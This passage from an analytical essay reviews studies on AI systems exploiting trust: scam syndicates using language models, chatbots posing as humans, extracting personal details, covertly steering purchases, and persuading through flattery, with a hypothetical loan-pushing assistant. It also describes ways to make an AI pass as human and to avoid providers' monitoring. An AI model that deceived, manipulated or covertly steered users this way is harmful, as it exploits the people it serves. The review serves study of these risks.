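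These participants were volunteers playing for small sums, mostly at the expense of a research budget, and fraudsters are not random volunteers. Liars also may not suffer much afterwards. Bond and DePaulo describe a double standard in which people imagine other liars as tormented but easily excuse their own lies and feel little anxiety, guilt or shame about them. The two findings are consistent if people mostly refuse to tell lies they could not excuse. In the scam compounds, workers' reluctance to lie makes little difference because managers threaten them with violence if they miss their quotas, though the syndicate still has to pay for guards to overcome that reluctance.

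An operator that staffed Robin with a thousand human advisers and told them all to push the bad loan would have to overcome each adviser's conscience. Some would go along and some would refuse, as Gneezy's senders did. A language model may also refuse, whether or not it feels anything, because developers train models to turn down some harmful requests. But copies of one model under the same instructions behave much alike, so an operator that finds wording the model will follow can get nearly all of them to comply. Gressel and colleagues needed one sentence of instructions to get commercial models to deny being AI. Likewise, a developer that trained a model to refuse reliably would stop every copy, which no employer can do with a workforce.

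### Giving oneself away

People are poor at spotting lies, so nervousness gives liars away less often than folklore suggests. Bond and DePaulo gathered 206 reports in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying, typically from a clip of about a minute. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

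In ordinary life, people's judgments about who is lying are even less useful than these figures suggest. Most of the experiments used equal numbers of lies and truths, a feature that *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) highlighted when it reanalysed the data. If only one statement in ten were a lie and people judged as they did in the laboratory, then out of 1,000 statements they would correctly identify 47 lies and mistake 351 truths for lies. About 12% of the statements they judged to be lies would actually be lies, hardly more than the 10% among all the statements.

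A machine probably gains little deceptive advantage from having no face. A scammer who types has no visible face either, and the experiments suggest that seeing a speaker's face does very little to help people detect lies. Judges who read a transcript did better than those who watched video without sound, and about as well as those who could both see and hear the speaker. Speakers with a strong motive to be believed looked less honest, even when they were telling the truth, but the motive made no significant difference to how truthful they sounded.

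An AI agent posing as a person has to hide that it is a machine, which a human scammer doesn't need to do. By default, a language model answers instantly, in long and faultless paragraphs, and never messages first. Gressel and colleagues had to add software that broke replies into short bursts, inserted small typing errors, waited a few minutes before answering and went offline at night. Some participants still grew suspicious, usually because their partner seemed to know too much, but nearly all of them eventually decided it was human.

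Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the liar and the judge already knew each other, so their results are weak evidence of how well someone could judge Robin after a year. In the closest comparisons they had, judges who had seen the speaker beforehand were right 56% of the time, against 52% for those who had not. Across the wider set of studies, judges were also more likely to believe a speaker they had seen before, which helps an exploiter with a persistent persona. The woman could not have caught Robin by its manner, because its manner was the same when it deceived her as when it booked the dentist.

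### Accomplices and punishment

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) observe in *Truthful AI* that people lie much less than they could. They draw on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's list of four forces that control behaviour, three of which act directly on liars. The law punishes fraud, perjury and false advertising. Through social norms, known liars lose friends and standing. The market for lies works badly because anyone paid to lie might turn whistleblower. The fourth force, the physical world, limits which lies people will believe, and Evans and colleagues expect this limit to work much the same way for machines.

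The other three restraints reach machines only indirectly. Many laws against falsehood require an intention to deceive, which is hard to attribute to software, so a court would have to hold whoever deployed the system responsible for words they did not choose. A program need not care about its social standing. Its owner may, but the owner may be unknown or may claim that the lie was an accident. And anyone who can afford the software and the computing could lie on a huge scale without asking anyone else to take part. Evans and colleagues argue that this indirectness could weaken each restraint, but they do not claim that the restraints disappear.

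Air Canada was held indirectly responsible for what its chatbot told a customer, and had to honour it even though nobody at the company had chosen the words. But the customer knew which company to pursue, and the company could pay. A victim of a covert persona may not know who is behind it, and whoever is responsible may be unable to pay.

The argument about accomplices also depends on whether the deception comes from the operator or the model. At Robin's operator, a manager has to ask for the line about loans, an engineer has to add it and somebody has to book the commissions. Only a handful of people could therefore blow the whistle, compared with thousands in a human sales force, though each of them knows that the practice is company policy. If the model instead picked up the habit through training on revenue, possibly nobody knows about it, so there may be nobody to report it.

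A scam syndicate that automates its conversations still needs accomplices. It pays $70 to $100 for each identity it uses on its social media profiles and can buy a replica of an investment website for a little over $200. It also needs launderers and protection. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that senior specialists take over to extract the money, because a mistake at that point can waste weeks of work. Automation would remove the low-level workers and leave far fewer witnesses, because those workers are the ones who talked. The researchers mapped the Myanmar division from floor plans that trafficking survivors sketched.

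Of the burdens that deception places on people, punishment is the one machines can reduce least, at least in this trade, because perpetrators are rarely caught. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that the authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of them, or one in 2,000. At those odds, a penalty equivalent to losing $1 million amounts to an expected loss of less than $500. The threat of punishment also did not reduce deception in most experiments where a sender could mislead a receiver, according to Behnk (2017), although some forms of it can work. Inside the compounds, punishment encourages deception, since workers are punished for failing to deceive.

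### Costs that can be higher for machines

Everything a chatbot writes passes through a computer that can store it, whereas a dishonest adviser who speaks to a client in person may leave no record. Evans and colleagues note that recording all of an AI system's statements would make it far easier to check than a person, who would need constant surveillance to be checked as closely. Robin's operator also has to write down the line about loans, while a sales manager could just hint at it aloud. An investigator who obtained that line could compare Robin's recommendations from before and after it was added. These records can expose the operator only if an outsider can get them before the operator deletes them.

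Exposing one AI agent's deception can also cast suspicion on others. When a human adviser cheats a client, the firm can say, perhaps truthfully, that he acted alone. Robin's copies share their training and instructions, so proof that one favoured the lender is evidence about all of them. Covert personas can change their names, but a platform that had identified one might find the others by their shared phrases and habits.

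An operator that rents its model from another company also faces the risk that the company may be able to read the conversations and can close the account, which would cut off every victim on the same day. Syndicates appear to take surveillance seriously. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues of strict orders to avoid Chinese models for fear that the government was watching, and 30 of the 34 said that workers were told to reach ChatGPT through a VPN, a service that hides where a connection comes from. Monitoring is less of a threat when the conversations look like ordinary friendship, as these do until somebody mentions an investment. An operator can also avoid a provider's monitoring by running an openly available model on its own machines, but it then has to pay for the machines and for skilled people to run them, who may reveal the scheme.

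## Experiments in which a chatbot wins trust and then makes a request

Deception benefits an operator only if people act on it. Six experiments recorded what people did when a chatbot asked them for something or nudged them towards it. Only one lasted longer than one session.

### A week with a stranger on WhatsApp

Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed the scam insiders, also tested whether an AI could build trust itself. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each volunteer texted with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other was an AI posing as a person. Both followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks but kept the friendship platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

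Of the 22 people who finished, about ten (46%) installed the app the AI recommended and about four (18%) installed the one the human recommended. Participants also trusted the AI more, based on the average of three questionnaires. If they had trusted both partners equally, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about seven times in 1,000 (p = 0.007). The AI's lead was clearest on emotional trust and on feeling connected to the partner. Its lead on reliability was small enough that chance could more easily explain it (p = 0.076). The AI's advantage therefore seems to have been mostly in rapport.

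The result for the apps is much less secure than the result for trust. Gressel and colleagues call the gap significant but give no p-value for it in their main text. Because everyone received both requests, only the participants who agreed to one and refused the other help show a difference. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, then six people complied only with the AI and none complied only with the human. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 3% of the time, which is below the usual 5% threshold for significance. If one of the four had refused the AI, the figure would be 7%, and if all four had, it would be 18%.

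The requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, each with a different pretext, so some participants may have preferred the productivity app regardless of who recommended it. The researchers could have checked this by swapping the apps for half the participants.

Another ten people started the experiment but withdrew, which Gressel and colleagues attributed to a lack of time or interest. Since every participant had both partners, the withdrawals removed the same people from both sides of the comparison and do not obviously favour the AI. But they probably inflate both percentages, because someone who is bored with a chat is unlikely to install an app to please their chat partner. If all ten had stayed and refused both requests, the figures would fall to 31% and 13%.

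The human partners came from a university, had six hours of training and did the chatting as part of their regular work. A scammer in a compound may have months of practice and face violence for missing a quota, so the experiment does not show that an AI outperforms real scammers. Participants also sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the AI, which was available all day. A syndicate would benefit from that availability, but because the messages were split so unevenly, it is unclear whether the AI was any better than the humans per message.

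Nobody asked the participants to install an app on the first day, and without that comparison we can't tell how much the week of friendship contributed. Some people may install a harmless app for any polite stranger, especially in a study they volunteered for.

Participants didn't know the persona was an AI, so its success may not carry over to assistants like Robin. "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real," one participant wrote after the researchers revealed the deception. When told that one of their partners had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly picked out which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but it is far better than guessing, so the conversations must have contained clues that participants had overlooked or explained away. Robin's user has always known that it is software. She might discount its sympathy for that reason, or she might confide in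 it more readily than in a person.

### Personal details given to a known chatbot

People can also comply with a chatbot that they know is a machine and do not much like. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots that differed in how they sought personal details. Each participant had one conversation and knew it was with an AI, but thought the study was about their experience of using it.

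An ordinary chatbot served as the comparison. A *direct* chatbot openly asked for personal details throughout the conversation. A *user-benefit* chatbot was supposed to answer the participant's question before asking for anything. A *reciprocal* chatbot also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and assured the participant of confidentiality.

All three data-seeking chatbots obtained significantly more details than the ordinary one, which rarely asked for any. Participants most often gave their age, hobbies and country, followed by their gender, nationality and job title. They revealed health conditions and income less often. Over 90% of those who talked to a data-seeking chatbot disclosed something. When Zhan and colleagues instead offered people a voluntary form in exchange for a more personalised chat, only 24% filled it in.

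The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected similar amounts of personal information, and both collected more than the reciprocal chatbot. But participants disliked their questions, expressing discomfort in about a third of conversations with the direct chatbot and a fifth of those with the user-benefit one. "I felt like I was being interrogated," one wrote. Participants trusted both chatbots less than the ordinary one and rated them as riskier for their privacy.

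Nobody reported feeling uncomfortable with the reciprocal chatbot, although a few found its stories "inauthentic". Participants trusted it about as much as the ordinary chatbot and found its questions about as relevant and justified. They also seem to have told it the truth more often. Zhan and colleagues confirmed that 40 participants had given false details, mostly by checking their answers against the recruitment site's records. Of these, 33 had talked to the direct or user-benefit chatbot and only four to the reciprocal one.

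Whether reciprocity is the "clear winner", as Zhan and colleagues call it, depends on what the operator wants. An operator that wants as many details as possible would do better with blunt questions, but sympathy would work better if it needs true details and wants the user to return. An assistant with a memory can collect details over months, so it has less reason to risk blunt questions. Counting the details disclosed also gives a hobby the same weight as an income, so the count is a poor measure of how much harm the disclosures could do.

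In this experiment, trust was a poor predictor of compliance. Participants trusted the direct chatbot less than the reciprocal one but gave it more details. They noticed that it was asking for too much, and many answered anyway. A developer who tested these chatbots only with a trust questionnaire would have missed most of this behavior.

The participants were also unusually practised at following study instructions. Each had completed at least 500 tasks on the recruitment site, with an approval rate of 98% or more. The chatbot was part of a university study, and people might be more guarded with an unknown chatbot they found online. But some participants gave the chatbot false details even though the recruitment site already had the correct ones, which suggests that they saw the chatbot as a risk.

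### Steered purchases and hidden advertising

Shopping experiments come closer to Robin's loan, although the sums are far smaller. In January 2024, 528 people in Britain spent ten minutes with a shopping assistant that ran on GPT-4, in an experiment reported in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024). The assistant discussed two novels by Haruki Murakami, and participants then said which they would want to buy. The researchers randomly set the assistant to favour one novel or the other and instructed it not to lie. Comparing the two groups, they estimated that about 36% of participants would have switched their choice if the assistant had favoured the other book.

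About 39% of participants did not notice the steering, and those who did were still more likely to choose the favoured book. But the purchase was hypothetical, and the researchers had told participants that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. The study also had no neutral assistant for comparison, so it is unclear how many people would have suspected steering when there was none. Those who reported steering were probably not just guessing, since 96% of them named the right book.

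Salvi and colleagues made the choice more realistic in early 2026. Their participants searched a catalogue of 5,495 books and expected to receive the one they picked. A fifth of the books were sponsored, so people who ignored sponsorship would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Among participants who used a search engine that listed sponsored books first, 22.4% picked a sponsored book. The share was 26.8% among those who used a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, which was not significantly higher than with the search engine. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people to take the sponsored books, 61.2% picked one.

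Talking to a chatbot made little difference unless it had a sales target. The five language models tested, each from a different developer, did not differ significantly in how well they sold.

Warning people helped very little. In one version, the researchers told participants in advance that the chatbot would promote certain books, and labeled each of those books "Sponsored". Of these participants, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, and the drop from 61.2% was small enough to be due to chance. In another version, the researchers told the chatbot to hide its sales pitch. The share choosing a sponsored book fell to 40.7%, about twice what would be expected by chance. Only 15% of participants reported any bias, compared with 22% when the chatbot tried to persuade them without hiding it. The published figures imply that about 10% suspected bias even when the chatbot described every book neutrally,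 so the hidden sales pitch raised little extra suspicion.

The chatbots seem to have succeeded partly by making the alternatives less appealing. They added caveats to the books that nobody had sponsored, or described them so flatly that they sounded dull. These two tactics were better predictors of people choosing a sponsored book than any of the ways the chatbots praised those books. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so this correlation does not prove that the tactics caused the choices. But it suggests that checking what Robin says about the loan it recommends may not be enough, because the unfair part could be what it says about the bank's loan, or what it leaves out.

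The two studies don't show that chatbots became better at hiding their steering between 2024 and 2026, because their participants faced different conditions. About 61% of Werner and colleagues' participants spotted the steering, but they knew about the seller, had only two books to compare and could earn a bonus for answering correctly. Most of Salvi and colleagues' participants had no such warning and were choosing from thousands of books.

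It is less clear whether the steering harmed participants. Salvi and colleagues offered everyone a dollar in place of the book, and about a third kept the book, with no significant difference between the versions. They take this as a sign that the chatbots had produced genuine conviction. It could also mean that most people did not care much which book they got, since about two-thirds took the dollar.

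The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. In the three versions with a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points. Most of those who had kept their book still kept it once they knew, which counts against calling this trust exploitation. But the offer was only a partial test, because participants could swap their book only for a dollar, not for the book they might have chosen without the sales pitch. The sponsored books were also random picks from lists of the best books of two decades, so ending up with one did little harm compared with taking a loan that costs $900 more than the bank's.

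Chatbots can also advertise in conversations that aren't about shopping. In *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024; also known as *Ads that Talk Back*), 179 people used a chatbot for about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals and drafting a cover letter. Some saw no advertising, some saw unlabelled product placements, and some saw placements with a "Sponsored" link. At least two-thirds of each group shown advertising noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. About half of those shown the link did not notice it.

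With the stronger of the two models tested, participants rated answers containing unlabelled advertising as more helpful and credible than answers with none. Each group had only about 30 people, so some of the differences in ratings may be due to chance. When Tang and colleagues had another AI model grade the chatbot on a standard set of tasks, the version with advertising scored lower in every category. If that grading is right, users' satisfaction would not have revealed the decline. When the researchers brought up advertising directly, participants described it as manipulative and intrusive.

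This experiment provides little evidence about compliance. It is better evidence that people can mistake advertising for advice than that such advertising leads them to buy. In the groups that received advertising, 27 people asked the chatbot about an advertised product, which shows some interest. But only seven participants clicked on any link, and nobody had to choose or buy anything.

### A donation after ten minutes

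A chatbot can also get people to give money away after a single conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared an AI with 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had collected more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each participant had a text conversation with the AI or a canvasser, or chatted with an AI about an unrelated subject, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

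Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more on average and those who had talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more, after adjusting for differences between participants. The AI was about three times as effective, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference between the AI and the canvassers is more certain, at 14.7 pence, plus or minus about 3.4 pence. Most of it came from larger donations, since the AI raised the share of people who gave anything by only six percentage points.

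The median conversation lasted ten minutes, and the participants and their partners were strangers. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human or AI, or ask them to guess, though some may have recognised the AI from its style. The result therefore does not fit clearly under either disclosed or covert personas. The request was also not obviously against participants' interests, since the charity was real and the AI was trying to raise money for it.

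Other experiments in the same research, which measured changes in political opinion, suggest how a stranger can be so persuasive. The AI beat even champion debaters. It wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, its lead disappeared. Participants' ratings of its arguments, and of how much they had learned, fell by nearly 12 points out of 100, while their sense of being understood fell by about seven. The AI's lead therefore seems to have come more from the amount of information it supplied than from rapport.

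People were also poor at judging that information. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to participants' sense that it had lied. This matters for Robin, because an assistant may not need a year of friendship to make a bad loan sound good. If many plausible claims are enough, trust may matter more for getting the user to listen or keeping her from checking elsewhere.

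The donation result may not apply in the same way, because asking for money is different from changing an opinion. Participants rated the AI as both more empathetic and more informative than the canvassers, so rapport may have contributed. The canvassers might have done better with prepared answers, but they had to type every message from scratch because the researchers had disabled pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations.

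About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people another £1 and asked again how much they wanted to donate. They could no longer detect any effect of the earlier conversation, whether with the AI or a canvasser. But a persistent persona could make its case again just before each request, much as Barnes expected. Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

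### A long relationship and a costly request

None of these six experiments combines a long relationship with a disclosed persona and a request against the user's interest.

| Study | Persona | Length of contact | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gressel and colleagues | Covert | Seven days, at least 15 minutes a day | Install a harmless app | 46% complied with the AI, 18% with a human |
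| Zhan and colleagues | Disclosed, with a hidden aim | One conversation | Reveal personal details | Over 90% disclosed something to the data-seeking chatbots |
| Werner and colleagues | Disclosed, openly serving a seller | Up to 10 minutes | Choose one of two novels, hypothetically | About 36% would have switched with the direction of steering |
| Tang and colleagues | Disclosed, with advertising labelled for some | About 30 minutes | None directly, only product placements | 27 people asked about a product and seven clicked any link |
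| Salvi and colleagues | Disclosed, with promotion labelled for some | One session, with a median of about 11 minutes for the whole study | Choose a sponsored book | 61% with a persuasive chatbot, 56% with labels and a warning, 22% with a search engine |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Participants not told | Median of 10 minutes | Donate part of a £1 bonus | 21 pence above the comparison group with the AI, 7 pence with canvassers |

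The experiment of Zhan and colleagues comes closest in one respect, because participants knew they were talking to an AI, and it obtained something of value while hiding its aim. But they had only just met the chatbot. Gressel and colleagues allowed a week for trust to grow, but their AI posed as a person and asked for something harmless. Even together, the two findings don't show how a week of friendship would affect people's willingness to reveal their income to a known AI. It might make them more willing, or it might give them time to grow wary. Salvi and colleagues likewise say that repeated contact could either strengthen the effect of a sales pitch or make users more sceptical.

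An experiment that tested Robin's case directly might give several hundred people a planning assistant for two months, after which an assistant would recommend a product that costs them part of a bonus. Half would get the recommendation from the familiar assistant, and half from a new one with a different name and manner but the same records of the user. Both assistants could tailor the recommendation equally well, so any difference between the halves would reflect the relationship. Some participants in each half would have to receive an honest recommendation instead, to show whether the familiar assistant made people more trusting in general or just less able to spot bad advice.

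Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the one with 22 people. Suppose that 30% would accept a bad recommendation from the new assistant and 40% from the familiar one. The researchers would need about 350 people to finish in each of those two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% threshold. If they lost participants at the rate Gressel and colleagues did in a single week, they would have to start with more than 500 in each. They could repay any money participants lost. Emotional attachment is harder to undo, and concern about it was one reason Gressel and colleagues stopped after seven days.

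## Experiments on trust in an AI over repeated use

Robin's operator spent a year on appointments before recommending the loan. Whether it needed to wait depends on how people come to trust an AI and whether they trust it less after it lets them down. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving people five short conversations in a row with the same adviser, usually a language model, and controlling how often it was right.

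### Five conversations with one adviser

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were tricky enough that people got only about half right, no better than guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with the adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first four conversations the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the participant, so anyone who ended up with its answer had switched.

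The researchers told participants only that they would talk to "an advisor" who might not always be correct. In the last of the four experiments, 94% of those who had talked to the AI recognised it as one when asked afterwards. The results are therefore better evidence about disclosed personas than about covert ones.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. The fifth question was one they had been unsure about. On that question, 95% switched to the adviser's answer if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. People this unsure would have switched about 40% of the time by chance. Each question had only two choices, so an adviser that had been wrong all four times was a good guide to which answer to avoid, and the 61% is hard to defend as a considered judgment. The same students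 rated that adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

The second experiment left out the feedback, and the adviser's record stopped mattering. The three figures were 90%, 88% and 89%.

The third experiment, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random. The fifth question was now one that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, so the adviser had to talk them out of a correct answer. With feedback, the adviser that had always been right succeeded 67% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong succeeded 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Each of these groups had only about 50 people, and the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. The adviser's record therefore made no detectable difference to what students did without feedback.

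| Experiment | Feedback | Fifth question | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Participant unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | Participant unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | Participant sure and correct | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | Participant sure and correct | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | Yes | Participant sure, correct half the time | 90% | 55% | not tested |
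| 4, human adviser | Yes | Participant sure, correct half the time | 51% | 45% | not tested |

In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with students who received no feedback, they switched to 81% of the true answers it argued for but only 48% of the false ones. Yet the group whose adviser was always wrong was no warier by the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

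Even with feedback, people could not tell why an adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, the researchers had instructed one adviser to always argue for the wrong answer. Students who had talked to it later rated honest error and deliberate instruction as about equally likely explanations, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. A woman who catches Robin in one bad recommendation may well think it was a glitch.

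The formula for updating on a clean record assumes that the user can tell a good turn from a bad one. The woman can easily check an appointment but not a loan, so Robin would get credit for handling the appointment well and escape blame for handling the loan badly.

### Trust before any record

In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, the AI persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it in the first conversation. After four correct answers, it persuaded 90%, an increase small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had expected people to start out wary and come to trust a good adviser, but they concluded that trust in language models seems to "start high and is lost rather than gained".

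This weakens the idea that a persona must earn trust before it can abuse it. An AI that people met five minutes ago may be persuasive enough to sway them on a subject they know little about. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes similar evidence from outside the quiz, in research by Luettgau and colleagues. After talking to an AI for 20 minutes, people reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships.

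The students had presumably used other chatbots before, so the adviser may have benefited from trust that other assistants had earned. If so, a new persona does not have to earn trust from scratch, unlike a newcomer in Friedman and Resnick's model. A dishonest operator could therefore launch one under a new name and start with much of the trust that honest operators had earned.

A good record still seems to help when the persona has to overcome a firm belief. In the third experiment, the adviser that had always been right talked 67% of people out of a correct answer if they had seen proof of its record, and only 38% if they hadn't. Part of that gap may come from self-doubt, because the feedback also showed people that they had been confidently wrong about two earlier questions. In the fourth experiment, the 83% baseline from the first conversation was inflated because the AI was mostly arguing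 for true answers. When Jones and colleagues made a fairer comparison, a good record raised the AI's success rate from 74% to 90%, but they had not planned that analysis in advance, and the result was only just significant.

So if the woman knew nothing about loans, Robin's operator might have sold her one in the first week. The year of good service would have helped the operator more if the woman had already decided to borrow from her bank.

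### Human advisers and flattery

The fourth experiment also compared the AI with human advisers. The 263 participants who received advice were adults recruited online, and all got feedback. Across all five conversations, including those where the adviser agreed with them, they ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's answer 65% of the time. A good record helped the AI much more than it helped human advisers. An AI that had always been right won over 90% of participants on the last question, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, which is no clear difference.

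The human advisers, though, were other participants with no special knowledge of the questions, and about half the time they had to argue against their own answer. Even when they defended a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One claimed that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall". Even if feedback then confirmed the adviser's answer, the explanation had already given the listener reason to doubt him. An adviser who knew the subject, such as a bank's loan officer, would presumably do better.

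Human advisers also struggled when they had to defend a false answer they had themselves rejected. They succeeded only 26% of the time on the last question, while the AI succeeded with 63% of its false answers. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may find it mentally taxing or socially uncomfortable to argue for something they think is untrue. Either would be another obstacle to deception that is smaller for an AI.

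To find out which tactics worked, the researchers had another language model label the contents of all 3,563 conversations. Flattery was the tactic most consistently associated with success. When the AI flattered someone in its opening message, the odds that they would come round to its answer were about two and a half times as high, even after adjusting for whether that person had begun by disagreeing. But the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so the AI may have flattered people who already seemed ready to agree. Flattery also can't be essential, because GPT-5, the model in the fourth experiment, was still very persuasive even though it flattered people in 8% of comparable conversations, against 40% for the older GPT-4.5.

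Participants who claimed expertise in the subject were no harder to persuade than others, but those who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. This suggests that willingness to check an argument mattered more than confidence in one's knowledge.

### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

The quiz adviser had little character, so these results mostly concern competence trust. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied rapport. The trial, run by researchers at Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, varied how *relationship-seeking* a model was. A relationship-seeking model jokes, expresses emotions, claims experiences of its own, gradually reveals things about itself and shows an interest in the user.

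Kirk and colleagues wanted finer control over a model's friendliness than written instructions would give them. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. The researchers collected thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one not, and used them to train a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that makes relationship-seeking replies more likely when added at one layer and less likely when subtracted. Adding half the vector has a weaker effect. Steering was also harder for users to undo than written instructions. In simulated tests, asking a steered model to change its manner hardly affected it, while models that had only received written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale.

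In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one of five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About 90% finished. Half discussed personal matters and the rest discussed politics. Half had a version that remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered more questions a month later.

At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions as more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to four points, because people had tired of the relationship-seeking versions and grown to like the cold ones. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful.

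As a measure of attachment, participants rated each week how sad they were that the conversations had ended. Users of the relationship-seeking versions were about six points sadder on average. Sadness rose over the month in every group, slightly faster with the relationship-seeking versions, while people's sense that the AI understood them fell. Users of the relationship-seeking versions were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by about six points. Kirk and colleagues call this a separation of "wanting" from "liking", which psychologists also see in addiction.

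The comparison with addiction needs some care. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when the daily conversations were about to end for good. And although 23% of people came to want the AI more while liking it less, about a quarter would have done so if everyone's ratings had drifted at random. The comparison between versions is better evidence. Roughly one additional person showed this pattern for every 23 who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one. When a warm version was combined with personal conversations, it was one additional person for every 11.

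Attachment peaked at a warmth of 0.5 on a scale where 1 is the warmest version, and warmer settings than that put people off. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.3.

Kirk and colleagues found that people's reliance on an AI depended more on what they discussed with it than on how warm it was. They measured reliance by asking whether people wished they could discuss problems with the AI between sessions, and whether they had used its information or acted on its advice. Discussing personal matters raised the score by nearly nine points, while a warm manner raised it by less than three. By the fourth week, people who discussed personal matters were also markedly more comfortable confiding in the AI than those who discussed politics. Memory had almost no effect on attachment, although participants could tell whether their version had it. In the first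 month, a pleasant manner may therefore do more than a good memory to win someone's affection. Robin's operator could still use memory to learn when the woman was short of money.

Participants had already settled on seeing the AI as a friend or a tool when the researchers first asked, after a week. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites earlier research consistent with this, suggesting that people need about a week of regular contact to form a relationship with a chatbot. Rapport thus seems to take days to form, whereas Jones and colleagues' participants accepted the AI's answers from the first conversation.

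The model in this trial never made a request that went against a participant's interest. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk that presented the results, Gausen said that influence builds up with repeated exposure. The trial supports this for some feelings, such as sadness at parting, but it did not measure whether people became easier to mislead.

### Loneliness and heavy use

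After four weeks, the relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on people's emotional health or on their loneliness and social connections. They lifted people's mood slightly more than the cold versions did after each conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. But they were no worse off than people who had talked to the AI only once, so they may have missed a benefit rather than been harmed.

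OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a trial of similar length, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each person had one of three voice or text versions of the chatbot and one of three conversation tasks. The outcomes included loneliness, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Voice users at first appeared less lonely than text users, but this difference disappeared among heavy users. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had.

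This doesn't prove that heavy use harms people. The researchers randomly assigned the version and the task, but not the amount of use beyond the minimum, and people who were already lonely may have talked to the chatbot for longer. Because everyone used ChatGPT, the trial also can't show how they would have felt after a month without it.

The best evidence of a benefit comes from shorter experiments. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports six studies, two of which tested a companion's effect on loneliness, in a single session and over a longer period. Another compared a companion with an assistant that showed no empathy, to see whether feeling heard accounted for the relief. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which reviews such research, reports that companions relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did, and about as much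 as talking to a human stranger. It also describes a study in which texting a randomly assigned human peer every day worked better than texting a companion. But the human pairs had met briefly in person, and the chatbot may have had no memory of earlier sessions.

These findings need not contradict the month-long trial. A conversation may relieve loneliness for an evening without reducing it over a month. Kirk and colleagues also recruited a cross-section of the public, many of whom may not have been lonely to begin with.

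A user can benefit from an AI companion and still be exploited by it. If the companion makes her evenings less lonely, she has a good reason to keep it, but that doesn't mean its advice about insurance is honest.

### Whether people are too vigilant to manipulate

Sceptics think this worry underrates people. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that humans are fairly good at deciding whom to trust and what to believe. He reasoned that if listeners had been easy to fool, speakers would have exploited them until there was no benefit in listening to anyone.

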